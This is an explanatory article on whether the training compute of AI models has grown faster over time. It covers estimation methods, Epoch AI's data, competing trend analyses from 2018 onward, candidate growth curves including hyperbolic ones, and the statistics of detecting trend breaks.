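# Testing whether the growth of AI training compute has accelerated

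## Training compute and the claims that its growth has changed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. It is one of the main inputs to AI progress, alongside data and better algorithms, and the easiest to quantify. The compute used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. It is less clear whether that growth has been steady. Since 2018, researchers have reported a sharp speed-up, a stall and a steady trend, sometimes after analyzing mostly the same models.

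Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Some older papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP. AlexNet, the image classifier that popularised deep learning in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 million times as much.

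### How researchers estimate it

Developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders usually reconstruct it, in one of two ways.

One way is to count the operations. During training a model handles each example twice over: a forward pass computes an output, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The forward pass costs about two operations per connection in the network, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs about twice that, because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer needs two separate calculations, one for its own weights and one to pass the error back to the layer before. That makes six operations per connection per example:

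training compute ≈ 6 × connections × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, the connections are roughly the parameters in use, and the examples are tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fuller calculation that included the effect of the training texts' length gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

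The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. An analyst who doesn't know the true figure has to assume one.

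AlexNet's training compute can be estimated by both methods. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the post that began the argument about growth rates, multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image and the factor of six, which gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The hardware method multiplies the peak speed of two graphics chips, 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, by about five and a half days of training and an assumed 33% utilisation. The two estimates differ by about 7%.

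Estimates agree that closely only when a paper reports its details. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its current database, grades each entry by how much the estimator had to guess. A "Confident" estimate has a 90% interval extending a factor of 3 either way, a "Likely" one a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is graded "Speculative" because its estimate rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Its true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from under 10²⁴ to over 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This uncertainty makes a recent change of pace harder to detect, because GPT-4 was one of the two largest models with an estimate in May 2024 and sits at the end of the series, where such a change would show.

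*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only the final training run, because papers often do not report the trial runs that developers use to choose a model's settings.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Plotted on an ordinary axis, forty-million-fold growth is useless to look at: nearly every model lies flat along the bottom and the last few shoot off the top. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that each equal step up the axis is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). If compute starts at C₀ and becomes g times larger every year, then after t years

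C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The second equation is a straight line with slope log₁₀ g, where g is the constant growth factor. An upward bend on this scale means that g is rising.

Training compute that grows by a factor of 4 each year (4x/year) has a slope of log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Its doubling time is 12 months × log 2 / log 4, which is 6 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a rate of 5x/year for leading language models since 2020, which is a slope of 0.7 OOM a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months.

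The logarithmic scale also suits the errors in the estimates, which are multiplicative. If every estimate were double the true value, the line would shift up by 0.3 OOM without changing slope. Only an error that drifts over the years can change the slope or create a false bend.

### Epoch AI's database

Much of the later evidence comes from one dataset. Sevilla and colleagues assembled it for their 2022 paper, and Epoch AI has extended it since. It covers notable models, and the definition matters because it decides which points are on the graph. As Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set out the rules in early 2024, a model had to meet at least one of four criteria:

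- an improvement on the best previous result on a recognised benchmark
- more than 1,000 citations
- historical importance
- significant use

The 2022 paper had compute estimates for 98 notable models released from 2010 onwards. By May 2024 there were 333.

More data does not correct for a selection rule that works differently in different years. Citations take time to build up, so for models from 2020 onwards Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement of which were notable. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the database as of June 2026, rates its coverage as thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for 2010 to 2018 and sparse before that. The criteria have also changed. The citation threshold is now 5,000, and a model can qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This cost criterion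 favours models that used a lot of compute. Few models from the early 2010s could have met it, so it may raise the recent end of the trend relative to the early end and make growth appear to have sped up.

### Earlier claims of a change, 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's post, published in May 2018, analyzed 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs that learned by playing against themselves. OpenAI chose systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published information for an estimate. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and the fitted trend showed it doubling every 3.4 months, or more than 11x/year (OpenAI rounded this to ten). Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period. OpenAI attributed part of the growth to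 better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Typical large runs used 1 to 8 graphics chips in 2012–2014 and 10 to 100 in 2014–2016.

The next year, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 in an addendum and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. Together, the two results amount to a claim that growth accelerated around 2012, from about 1.4x/year to more than 11x/year. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older estimates, but errors of that size would not explain such a large change.

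Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's graph and found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used only about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Returning to OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with around 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. In 2022, Lohn and Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors made OpenAI's rate of growth unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

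It is harder to say how far this was a real stall, because Lyzhov was comparing record-setting models, and a few extreme models can strongly affect that trend. Readers of the post disagreed about one of them, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar. Lyzhov had estimated its training compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, while an earlier calculation gave 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have left the trend roughly on track. The two estimates differed mainly over whether DeepMind had trained 12 agents for 44 days each or 600 agents for 14 days each. A further correction lowered the figure to 6 × 10²², a fortieth of the highest estimate. AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other models of 2017 that almost anything after it looked like a slowdown. When Sevilla and colleagues excluded it and its sibling AlphaGo Master from the series of record-setting models, growth after 2015 looked much like growth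 before.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", published in February 2022, was the first paper to use a much larger sample, 123 systems going back to 1952. It divided the history into three eras. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months. From around 2010, with the arrival of deep learning, it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, a separate group of large-scale models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the main trend. Compute for this group doubled about every 10 months. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, with each doubling time converted into a growth factor.

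| Analysis | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | Well-known results, 1959–2012 | about 2 years | about 1.4x/year |
| OpenAI | Large, well-known results, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5x/year |
| Lyzhov | Largest runs, 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4x/year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | about 1.5x/year |
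| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3x/year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3x/year |

Sevilla and colleagues could closely reproduce OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months. Their data gave 3.7 months for the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, 4.5 months from AlphaZero to February 2022, and 5.7 months for the two periods combined. Growth is faster in each period than in the whole because the fitted line drops between them, from about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of the first to about 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the second. The first period ends with a cluster of exceptionally large models, which makes its line steeper, while the second starts with models of more typical size. A good part of OpenAI's short doubling time is therefore due to when its data series ended.

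According to the paper, this could reflect either a single trend that slowed somewhat after 2017 or a new group of expensive models that split off from a main trend, which continued as before. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second interpretation because the main trend had nearly the same doubling time before and after 2016 (5.3 and 5.9 months), the single-trend account had failed to predict what came after 2017, and companies had begun to spend far more on a few flagship projects. One outside estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million.

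The analysis is weakest in how it identifies the large-scale group. The authors first picked the models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Models selected for standing far above their neighbours will form a higher line whether or not they are a different kind of project, so the gap between the lines is poor evidence for two populations. Moving the threshold changed the doubling times little, but the main fit for the large-scale group uses only 16 models, and the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. The authors were not confident in the distinction and acknowledged that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise.

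### What "accelerated" means

Growth has accelerated if the annual growth factor has risen. Larger absolute increases are not enough. If compute goes from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64 units in successive years, it increases by 3, then 12, then 48 units, but its growth has not accelerated because the factor is 4 every year. If the last figure were 96 instead, the factor would rise from 4 to 6 in the final year.

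By that definition, growth accelerated around 2010 or 2012, as both OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues found. It is unclear whether the growth factor has risen again since 2010, either at a particular date or gradually over the whole period. The answer may differ between notable models as a whole and frontier models, which are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. In May 2024, Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration among notable models but found a slowdown among frontier models.

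Epoch AI recommends using the past growth rate as the starting point for forecasts of future training runs, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 at 4x per year and about 7,800 at 6x per year. A forecaster who missed a rise from 4x to 6x would therefore underestimate training compute five years ahead by a factor of about 7.6.

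## The growth curves being compared

Training compute could start growing faster at a particular date, jump once and then grow at its old rate, or accelerate gradually with no turning point. Each pattern has its own equation, and an analyst can only detect the patterns whose equations they fit. In May 2024, Epoch AI fitted four curves: a simple exponential, a kink, a break with a jump, and hyperbolic growth. The table adds two that Epoch AI did not fit, a pure jump in level and a quadratic, because they fill gaps between the others.

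In the equations, t is time in years, τ is the date of a break, and D equals 0 before τ and 1 afterwards. T is the singularity date, when a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. The other letters are numbers that set the curve's height and steepness.

| Curve | log₁₀ C(t) | Free parameters | Shape on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | α + βt | 2 | one straight line |
| Kink | α + βt + γD(t − τ) | 4 | two straight lines that meet |
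| Jump in level | α + βt + δD | 4 | two parallel lines with a step between them |
| Break with a jump | α + βt + δD + γD(t − τ) | 5 | two unconnected lines |
| Quadratic | α + βt + κt² | 3 | a steady bend |
| Hyperbolic | log₁₀ A − a log₁₀(T − t) | 3 | a bend that steepens until it is vertical at T |

Every fit also estimates how widely models scatter around the curve. That adds one parameter to all six, so the table leaves it out.

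### Straight lines and breaks

In the simple exponential, β is the slope. A kink adds γ to the slope at date τ, which changes the growth factor from 10^β to 10^(β + γ) without a jump in compute. OpenAI's two growth rates, before and after 2012, describe a kink. A negative γ makes the kink a slowdown, but Epoch AI's tables label the curve "discrete acceleration" whether γ is positive or negative.

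A pure jump multiplies compute by 10^δ at one date without changing the slope. For example, developers might triple their spending on every large training run, then keep raising their budgets at the old pace. Compute would be three times what it would otherwise have been from then on, but the growth factor would immediately return to its old value.

A break with a jump changes both the level and the slope of the trend. Fitting one means fitting a separate line on each side of the break date, so the second line can start above or below the end of the first. Sevilla and colleagues' reanalysis of OpenAI's trend had this form, with a drop between the two lines.

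Each extra parameter lets a curve fit the data more closely, even if it is only fitting noise, so the usual scoring methods penalize extra parameters. Epoch AI penalized its two break curves more than the table suggests. Its scores and p-values for 333 notable models are consistent with each other only if the kink had three more parameters than the simple exponential and the break with a jump had four more, but the equations need only two and three more. For the hyperbola, the same calculation gives one extra parameter, as in the table. The article gives no reason for the larger penalty, which somewhat worsens the scores of both break curves.

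### An example from 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If the training compute of the largest models grew from there at a steady 4x/year, after six years it would be 4⁶ = 4,096 times as large, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If there was a kink at the start of 2023, with growth rising from 4x/year to 6x/year, three years at each pace would multiply compute by 4³ × 6³ = 13,824, to about 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. If compute instead tripled at the start of 2023 and kept growing at 4x/year, it would grow by a factor of 3 × 4⁶ = 12,288, to about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

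| Start of year | Steady 4x/year | Kink to 6x/year in 2023 | Threefold jump in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (after the break) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 5.4 × 10³⁰ | 9.4 × 10²⁹ |

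In 2026 the kink and the jump are 12% apart. That is well within the error of even a "Confident" estimate, so an analyst couldn't tell which had happened from any single model from that year. Models from 2023 and 2024 would help more, because the jump shows up at once while the kink takes time to build. But the gap between the two curves is never more than a factor of 3 in those years, and by 2025 it is down to 1.3. Telling the curves apart would take many models from soon after the break.

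For a forecaster the difference is large. By 2030, the kink leads to almost six times as much compute as the jump.

### Gradual acceleration

A quadratic in log compute is the simplest curve that bends smoothly. Its slope is β + 2κt. If κ is positive, the slope rises by the same amount every year, so the annual growth factor grows exponentially. For example, if compute grows at 4x/year in 2010 and 8x/year in 2024, the quadratic gives about 5.7x/year in 2017 and 16x/year in 2038. With positive κ, compute eventually grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. If κ is negative, the same equation describes a slowdown.

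Smooth acceleration is easy to mistake for a kink, a sudden change in slope. Climate researchers face the same problem when they test whether global warming has accelerated. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if a trend accelerates continuously, a test for a break will, given enough data, reject the no-break hypothesis and date a break that never occurred. A kink detected in training compute is therefore evidence that the slope has changed, but much weaker evidence that anything in particular happened on that date.

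Different smooth bends are also hard to tell apart. Vera-Valdés compares the quadratic with a gentler curve built on t × log t, whose acceleration fades over time. On temperature data for 1970–2025, the terms that produce the two bends have a correlation of 0.97 once the straight-line part is removed, so testing for one is nearly the same as testing for the other. However, the gentler curve gives a forecast with less warming when both are extended to 2050.

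Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that the change of pace around 2010 might mean growth was accelerating smoothly over the long run. But the only smooth curve it fitted, apart from a straight line, was a hyperbola.

### Hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the rate at which compute increases is proportional to its current level. Suppose that the rate of increase instead rises slightly faster than the level:

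dC/dt = k × C^(1 + 1/a)

with k and a both positive. Dividing both sides by C^(1 + 1/a) and integrating gives

a × C^(−1/a) = k × (T − t)

where T comes from the constant of integration. Solving for C gives the hyperbola:

C(t) = A × (T − t)^(−a), with A = (a/k)^a

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and C goes to infinity. The logarithmic growth rate, dC/dt divided by C, is

growth rate = a / (T − t)

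A logarithmic growth rate of r corresponds to a growth factor of e^r, so 4x/year is a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39.

A hyperbola with T = 2052 that grows at 4x/year in 2010 has a = 42 × 1.39, or about 58, because T is then 42 years away. By 2024, T is 28 years away, so the growth rate is 58/28, or about 2.1, and the growth factor is 8x/year. By 2038, the remaining time has halved to 14 years and the growth factor is 64x/year. A quadratic with the same growth factors in 2010 and 2024 would reach only 16x/year by 2038. The hyperbola's doubling time falls linearly, from 6 months in 2010 to 4 months in 2024 and zero in 2052.

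The annual growth factor of this curve doubles in 14 years, but the acceleration is harder to detect than that suggests because the curve is close to straight on a logarithmic scale. A straight line between its 2010 and 2024 values never differs from it by more than about 0.5 OOM, a factor of 3.3, while compute rises by more than 10 OOM. The curve is this straight because a is large. The rate of increase is proportional to C^1.017, so a tenfold rise in compute raises the relative growth rate by only 4%.

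### Feedback and the singularity date

Hyperbolic growth is usually explained by feedback, in which having more of something raises its growth rate. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a simple version for human history. In this model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so doubling the population makes technology improve twice as fast. Technology in turn limits how many people the land can feed. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is the equation above with a = 1.

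For computing, AI itself would be part of the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several possible routes, including AI that designs better chips or develops new tools for manufacturing them. Epoch AI mentions a financial route, in which investors who expect AI to produce explosive economic growth pay for much more compute.

Ord uses a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show how such a loop can reach infinity. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times.

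No one will train a model with infinite compute, so the equation must stop holding before T. Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model shows that some effect missing from the model must take over first. Until then, the curve may still describe growth over many orders of magnitude, just as an exponential describes the early spread of an epidemic that later slows for lack of people to infect.

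Ord also shows that real feedback loops are unlikely to reach infinity at a finite date. The time each turn of the loop takes would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit before T. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen by any date, and compute stays finite however much each turn adds. New chips, data centres and training runs all take time, so a true singularity in training compute is very implausible.

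This does not rule out faster-than-exponential growth. With a fixed turnaround time, growth in Ord's examples still accelerates without limit, but compute never becomes infinite at a finite date. One intermediate case is dC/dt = C × log C, in which the logarithm of compute grows exponentially. A test that includes a hyperbola is best understood as a test for an increasing growth rate, with the singularity date as one way to describe how fast that rate increases.

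### Different equations with the same name

The word "hyperbolic" does not always refer to the curve derived above. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight curves on measures of AI capability, uses

y = a + b / (T − t)

One of the measures it applies this equation to is already a logarithm. If y is the logarithm of compute, the growth rate is proportional to 1/(T − t)², so it rises much more steeply than in the power-law form. Starting from 4x/year in 2010 with T = 2052, growth reaches about 23x/year in 2024, compared with 8x/year under the power law. For it to reach only 8x/year, T would have to be 2086. Two analysts using different forms could therefore find the same acceleration in the same data but report singularity dates 34 years apart.

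Epoch AI's 2024 article calls one of its curves hyperbolic but doesn't give the equation. Both hyperbolic forms have three parameters, one more than the simple exponential, so the published scores are compatible with either. The article also gives no singularity date or recent growth factor for the curve. Its results show how well hyperbolic growth performed compared with the simple exponential, but not how fast compute was growing in 2024.

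*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) defines "superexponential" growth as growth with a positive third derivative, meaning that the acceleration is itself increasing. An ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative, so steady growth of 4x/year would count as superexponential under this definition.

### How the curves contain one another

One curve is nested in another if fixing some of the second curve's parameters gives the first. The simple exponential is nested in the kink (γ = 0), the jump (δ = 0) and the quadratic (κ = 0). The kink and the pure jump are both nested in the break with a jump. Neither the kink nor the hyperbola is nested in the other.

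The simple exponential is also a limiting case of the hyperbola. If T and a grow together with a/T fixed at a rate r, the curve (1 − t/T)^(−a) approaches e^(rt), where time is measured from the start of the data. In the earlier example, moving T from 2052 to 2150 lowers the growth factor in 2024 from 8x/year to 4.7x/year, and moving it to 2500 lowers it to 4.2x/year. If T is far enough away, no dataset could distinguish the hyperbola from steady growth of 4x/year.

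A more flexible curve can always fit the data at least as well as a simpler curve that is a special case of it, because it can take the same shape. A better fit is therefore evidence for acceleration only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

The ordinary hyperbola, with a > 0 and T after the last data point, can describe only accelerating growth. When growth is slowing, its closest fit approaches the simple exponential. To describe a slowdown, T would have to lie before the data and a would have to be negative, which gives C = A(t − T)^|a|, a curve whose growth rate falls over time. A quadratic can describe either acceleration or slowdown, as long as κ can take either sign. In its 2026 study of capabilities, Epoch AI restricted the quadratic to upward bends as well.

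Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of frontier models, where growth slowed, scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, in which lower is better and each parameter adds a fixed penalty. The hyperbola scored 36.7 points worse than the simple exponential. Judging by the other figures in the same table, the penalty for one parameter was only about 4.5 points. If the hyperbola had been free to straighten into an exponential, it could have fit the data equally well and scored worse by only that penalty.

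The fitted curve must have kept an upward bend that the data did not have. Epoch AI may have limited how distant T could be, the fitting procedure may have stopped early, or the equation may have had no straight-line limit. In any of these cases, the size of that gap is a poor measure of how strongly the frontier data count against acceleration.

### Hyperbolas fitted to history

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The fitted exponent a was 0.99, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

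By 2020 the forecast had already failed. Roodman (2020) pointed out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half. The date was also less certain than the original margin of about five and a half years suggested. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve with a = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

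Kremer took the population series back a million years. Annual growth rose from about 0.0003% at the start to about 0.6% in 1800 and 2% in the 1960s, roughly in proportion to population until growth levelled off. Kremer accounted for the levelling-off by extending the model so that population growth falls once incomes are high enough.

Roodman fitted the hyperbolic equation, with random shocks added, to the total output of the world economy from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added the shocks partly in the hope of making infinite output avoidable, but it remained unavoidable in the model. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model has a median singularity date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median is 1527.

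The model also fits some periods better than others. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the paths the model simulated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes much the same history as a combination of three exponentials, the first for the hunting era. On a logarithmic scale, that is close to a line with two upward bends. So even with thousands of years of data, people can still disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few steps.

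There is a similar disagreement about computing. Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec modelled computer progress with feedback strong enough to produce a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, as Ord recounts, thought the long-run data already showed faster-than-exponential growth, but preferred a double exponential because it stays finite.

A serious objection to extending these historical fits is that the acceleration has stopped. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that output per person in the world's leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. A hyperbola fitted to the last 12,000 years gives that period little weight. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an online post by one of Roodman's colleagues, notes that the model puts a 50% chance on annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. Requiring the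 model to start from 2% growth in 2020 moves that date to about 2110 or later.

The reply is that the feedback theory would predict steady growth since the nineteenth century. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas and so raised output further, and growth accelerated. Davidson argues that this loop weakened with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. As the loop weakened, growth became steady. It could accelerate again if AI systems came to do the work of researchers, since higher output could then pay for more AI systems.

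This is a good defence of the mechanism, but it means that the fitted curve alone is not a forecast. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether the loop is working, which the curve doesn't show. The same would be true of a hyperbola that fitted training compute well from 2010 to 2024. To expect it to continue, one would also need evidence that compute was growing faster because there was more of it, for example through AI-designed chips or revenue from AI, and not because investors had raised their spending for a few years.

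## Fitting the curves and choosing between them

The training compute of notable models scatters so widely around its trend that a bend is hard to judge by eye. The 333 models that Epoch AI analyzed in 2024 lie about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the fitted line (root mean square), a factor of more than 60 in either direction. Epoch AI fitted a straight line, searched for the best break date, scored each curve, and then repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets.

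### Fitting a line and searching for a break

For the simple exponential, the analyst regresses the logarithm of each model's training compute on its release date. Least squares picks the α and β that give the smallest residual sum of squares:

RSS = Σ (log₁₀ Cᵢ − α − βtᵢ)²

Here Cᵢ and tᵢ are the training compute and release date of model i. Without the logarithm, GPT-4 and a few other very large models would almost entirely determine the fit, because a 50% error on GPT-4 is larger in FLOP than the total training compute of nearly any other model.

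A kink adds a column to the regression, equal to zero before the break date τ and to t − τ afterwards. With τ fixed, the model can still be fitted by ordinary least squares, so the analyst fits it at each candidate date and keeps the date with the lowest RSS. Epoch AI kept the date with the lowest BIC, which is the same date because every candidate model has the same number of parameters.

Break dates near either end of the data need care, because a line through three or four models can have almost any slope. Epoch AI excluded breaks that left fewer than ten models (3% of the 333 notable models) on one side. The econometrician Bruce Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out 15% at each end, which here would be 50 models. The looser limit allows more recent break dates, but it also allows some absurd fits, with the interval for growth after the kink extending above 100,000x/year.

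A plot of RSS against the break date shows how well the data determine that date. A sharp V means that one date fits much better than its neighbours, while a shallow curve suggests a weak break or none. Hansen found a shallow curve for US economic growth, with its lowest point at the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval for the break date that was about three years wide. Another method, designed to handle small breaks, gave a thirty-year interval, from 1981 to 2011.

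### Scoring the fits

R², the share of variation that a curve explains, is not useful for choosing between these curves because it does not penalize extra parameters.

The likelihood of a curve is the probability density it gives to the observed data. If models scatter normally around the curve, with the same spread throughout, the likelihood ratio depends only on the two residual sums:

likelihood ratio = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀) = n × ln(RSS₀ / RSS₁)

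The subscript 0 marks the simple exponential, 1 marks the richer curve, and n is the number of models. If growth is in fact steady and the richer curve has q extra parameters of the ordinary kind, this quantity follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The chi-squared test compares the observed ratio with that distribution.

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) subtract a fixed charge for each parameter instead. With k parameters in total,

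AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

A lower score is better. A curve with q extra parameters therefore has the lower AIC if its likelihood ratio statistic is above 2q, and the lower BIC if the statistic is above q ln n, where n is the number of AI models. For 333 models, the BIC threshold is 5.81q.

| Extra parameters | Needed for AIC | Needed for p < 0.05 | Needed for BIC, 333 models |
|---|---|---|---|
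| 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

A curve with two extra parameters has a better BIC than the simpler curve only if it reduces the residual sum of squares by more than 3.4%, whereas a reduction of 1.8% is enough to pass the 5% test. The BIC threshold is a likelihood ratio statistic of 11.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.003. A statistic of 9 would give p = 0.011, which most researchers would call significant, but the curve's BIC would still be worse by 2.6 points. With the heavier penalties that Epoch AI appears to have used, the thresholds were 17.4 for the kink and 23.2 for the break with a jump.

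AIC errs in the opposite direction, toward overly complex curves. If growth is steady, it still selects a curve with two unnecessary parameters over the straight line 13.5% of the time, however many AI models are in the dataset.

BIC penalises extra parameters heavily because it approximates a Bayesian comparison in which those parameters could have a very wide range of values. If both curves were equally plausible to begin with, a BIC difference of 6 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The approximation assumes about as much prior knowledge of a parameter as a single data point would supply, and one AI model provides very little information about a change in slope. For a kink halfway through 2010–2024, with releases spread evenly, that amounts to treating a 60-fold change in the annual growth factor, such as from 4x/year to 240x/year, as unremarkable. Nobody expects a change that large.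 A rise from 4x/year to 6x/year is far more plausible, and BIC penalises it too heavily. A BIC score that favours the simple exponential is therefore decent evidence against a huge acceleration but weak evidence against a modest one.

All three scores also treat each model as independent evidence. Models from the same developer share chips, budgets and sometimes code, so they may lie above or below the trend together. In that case, 333 models contain less information than the formulas assume, and the likelihood ratio overstates the evidence for a bend. Vera-Valdés found a strong version of this problem in monthly temperature data, where allowing for errors that persist from month to month raised the t-statistic needed for significance at the 5% level from 1.96 to about 2.5.

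### When the data choose the break date

If the analyst had picked the break date before seeing the data, the standard tool would be the Chow test, which compares one line for the whole period with a fit that can change at τ:

F(τ) = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁(τ)) / q] / [RSS₁(τ) / (n − m)]

Here q is the number of coefficients that may change at τ and m is the total number of coefficients. The ordinary p-value for F is valid only for a date fixed in advance.

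The usual chi-squared theory doesn't apply to a test for a break in the trend, partly because the break date, τ, has no meaning if there is no break (Hansen, 1992). When γ, the change in slope, is zero, every τ gives the same straight line. The theory requires each parameter to have a true value that its estimate approaches as data accumulate, and τ has no true value in this case.

The search also picks the best of many results. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates split the models almost the same way, so the false-alarm rate for a break search is lower, but still well above 5%.

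Choosing the date from a graph raises the same problem. Hansen's example is the 1974 oil shock, which economists believed had slowed growth because they had already seen the slowdown. An analyst who tested for a break at the release of ChatGPT because the points seemed to bend there would be doing the same thing.

The statistician Robert Davies worked on this problem in 1977 and 1987 and derived an approximate upper limit for the p-value. For a kink, where only the slope changes, it is

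p ≤ P(χ²₁ > M) + V × e^(−M/2) / √(2π)

M is the highest likelihood ratio found in the search. V is the sum of all the rises and falls in the square root of the likelihood ratio as τ moves across the range. If the square root rises from zero to a single peak and falls back to zero, V is 2√M. The likelihood ratio needed for p = 0.05 is then 7.8, about double the 3.8 needed if the date were fixed in advance.

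When the likelihood ratio has a single peak across the possible break dates, Davies's formula gives the same p-value as a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom. Epoch AI appears to have counted three parameters for its kink, one more than the equation has, and a test with three gives a p-value that roughly allows for the search for the break date. This does not work for a break with a jump, because Davies's formula applies only when the likelihood ratio changes smoothly with the break date. With a jump, the ratio changes abruptly each time a model moves from one side of the break to the other.

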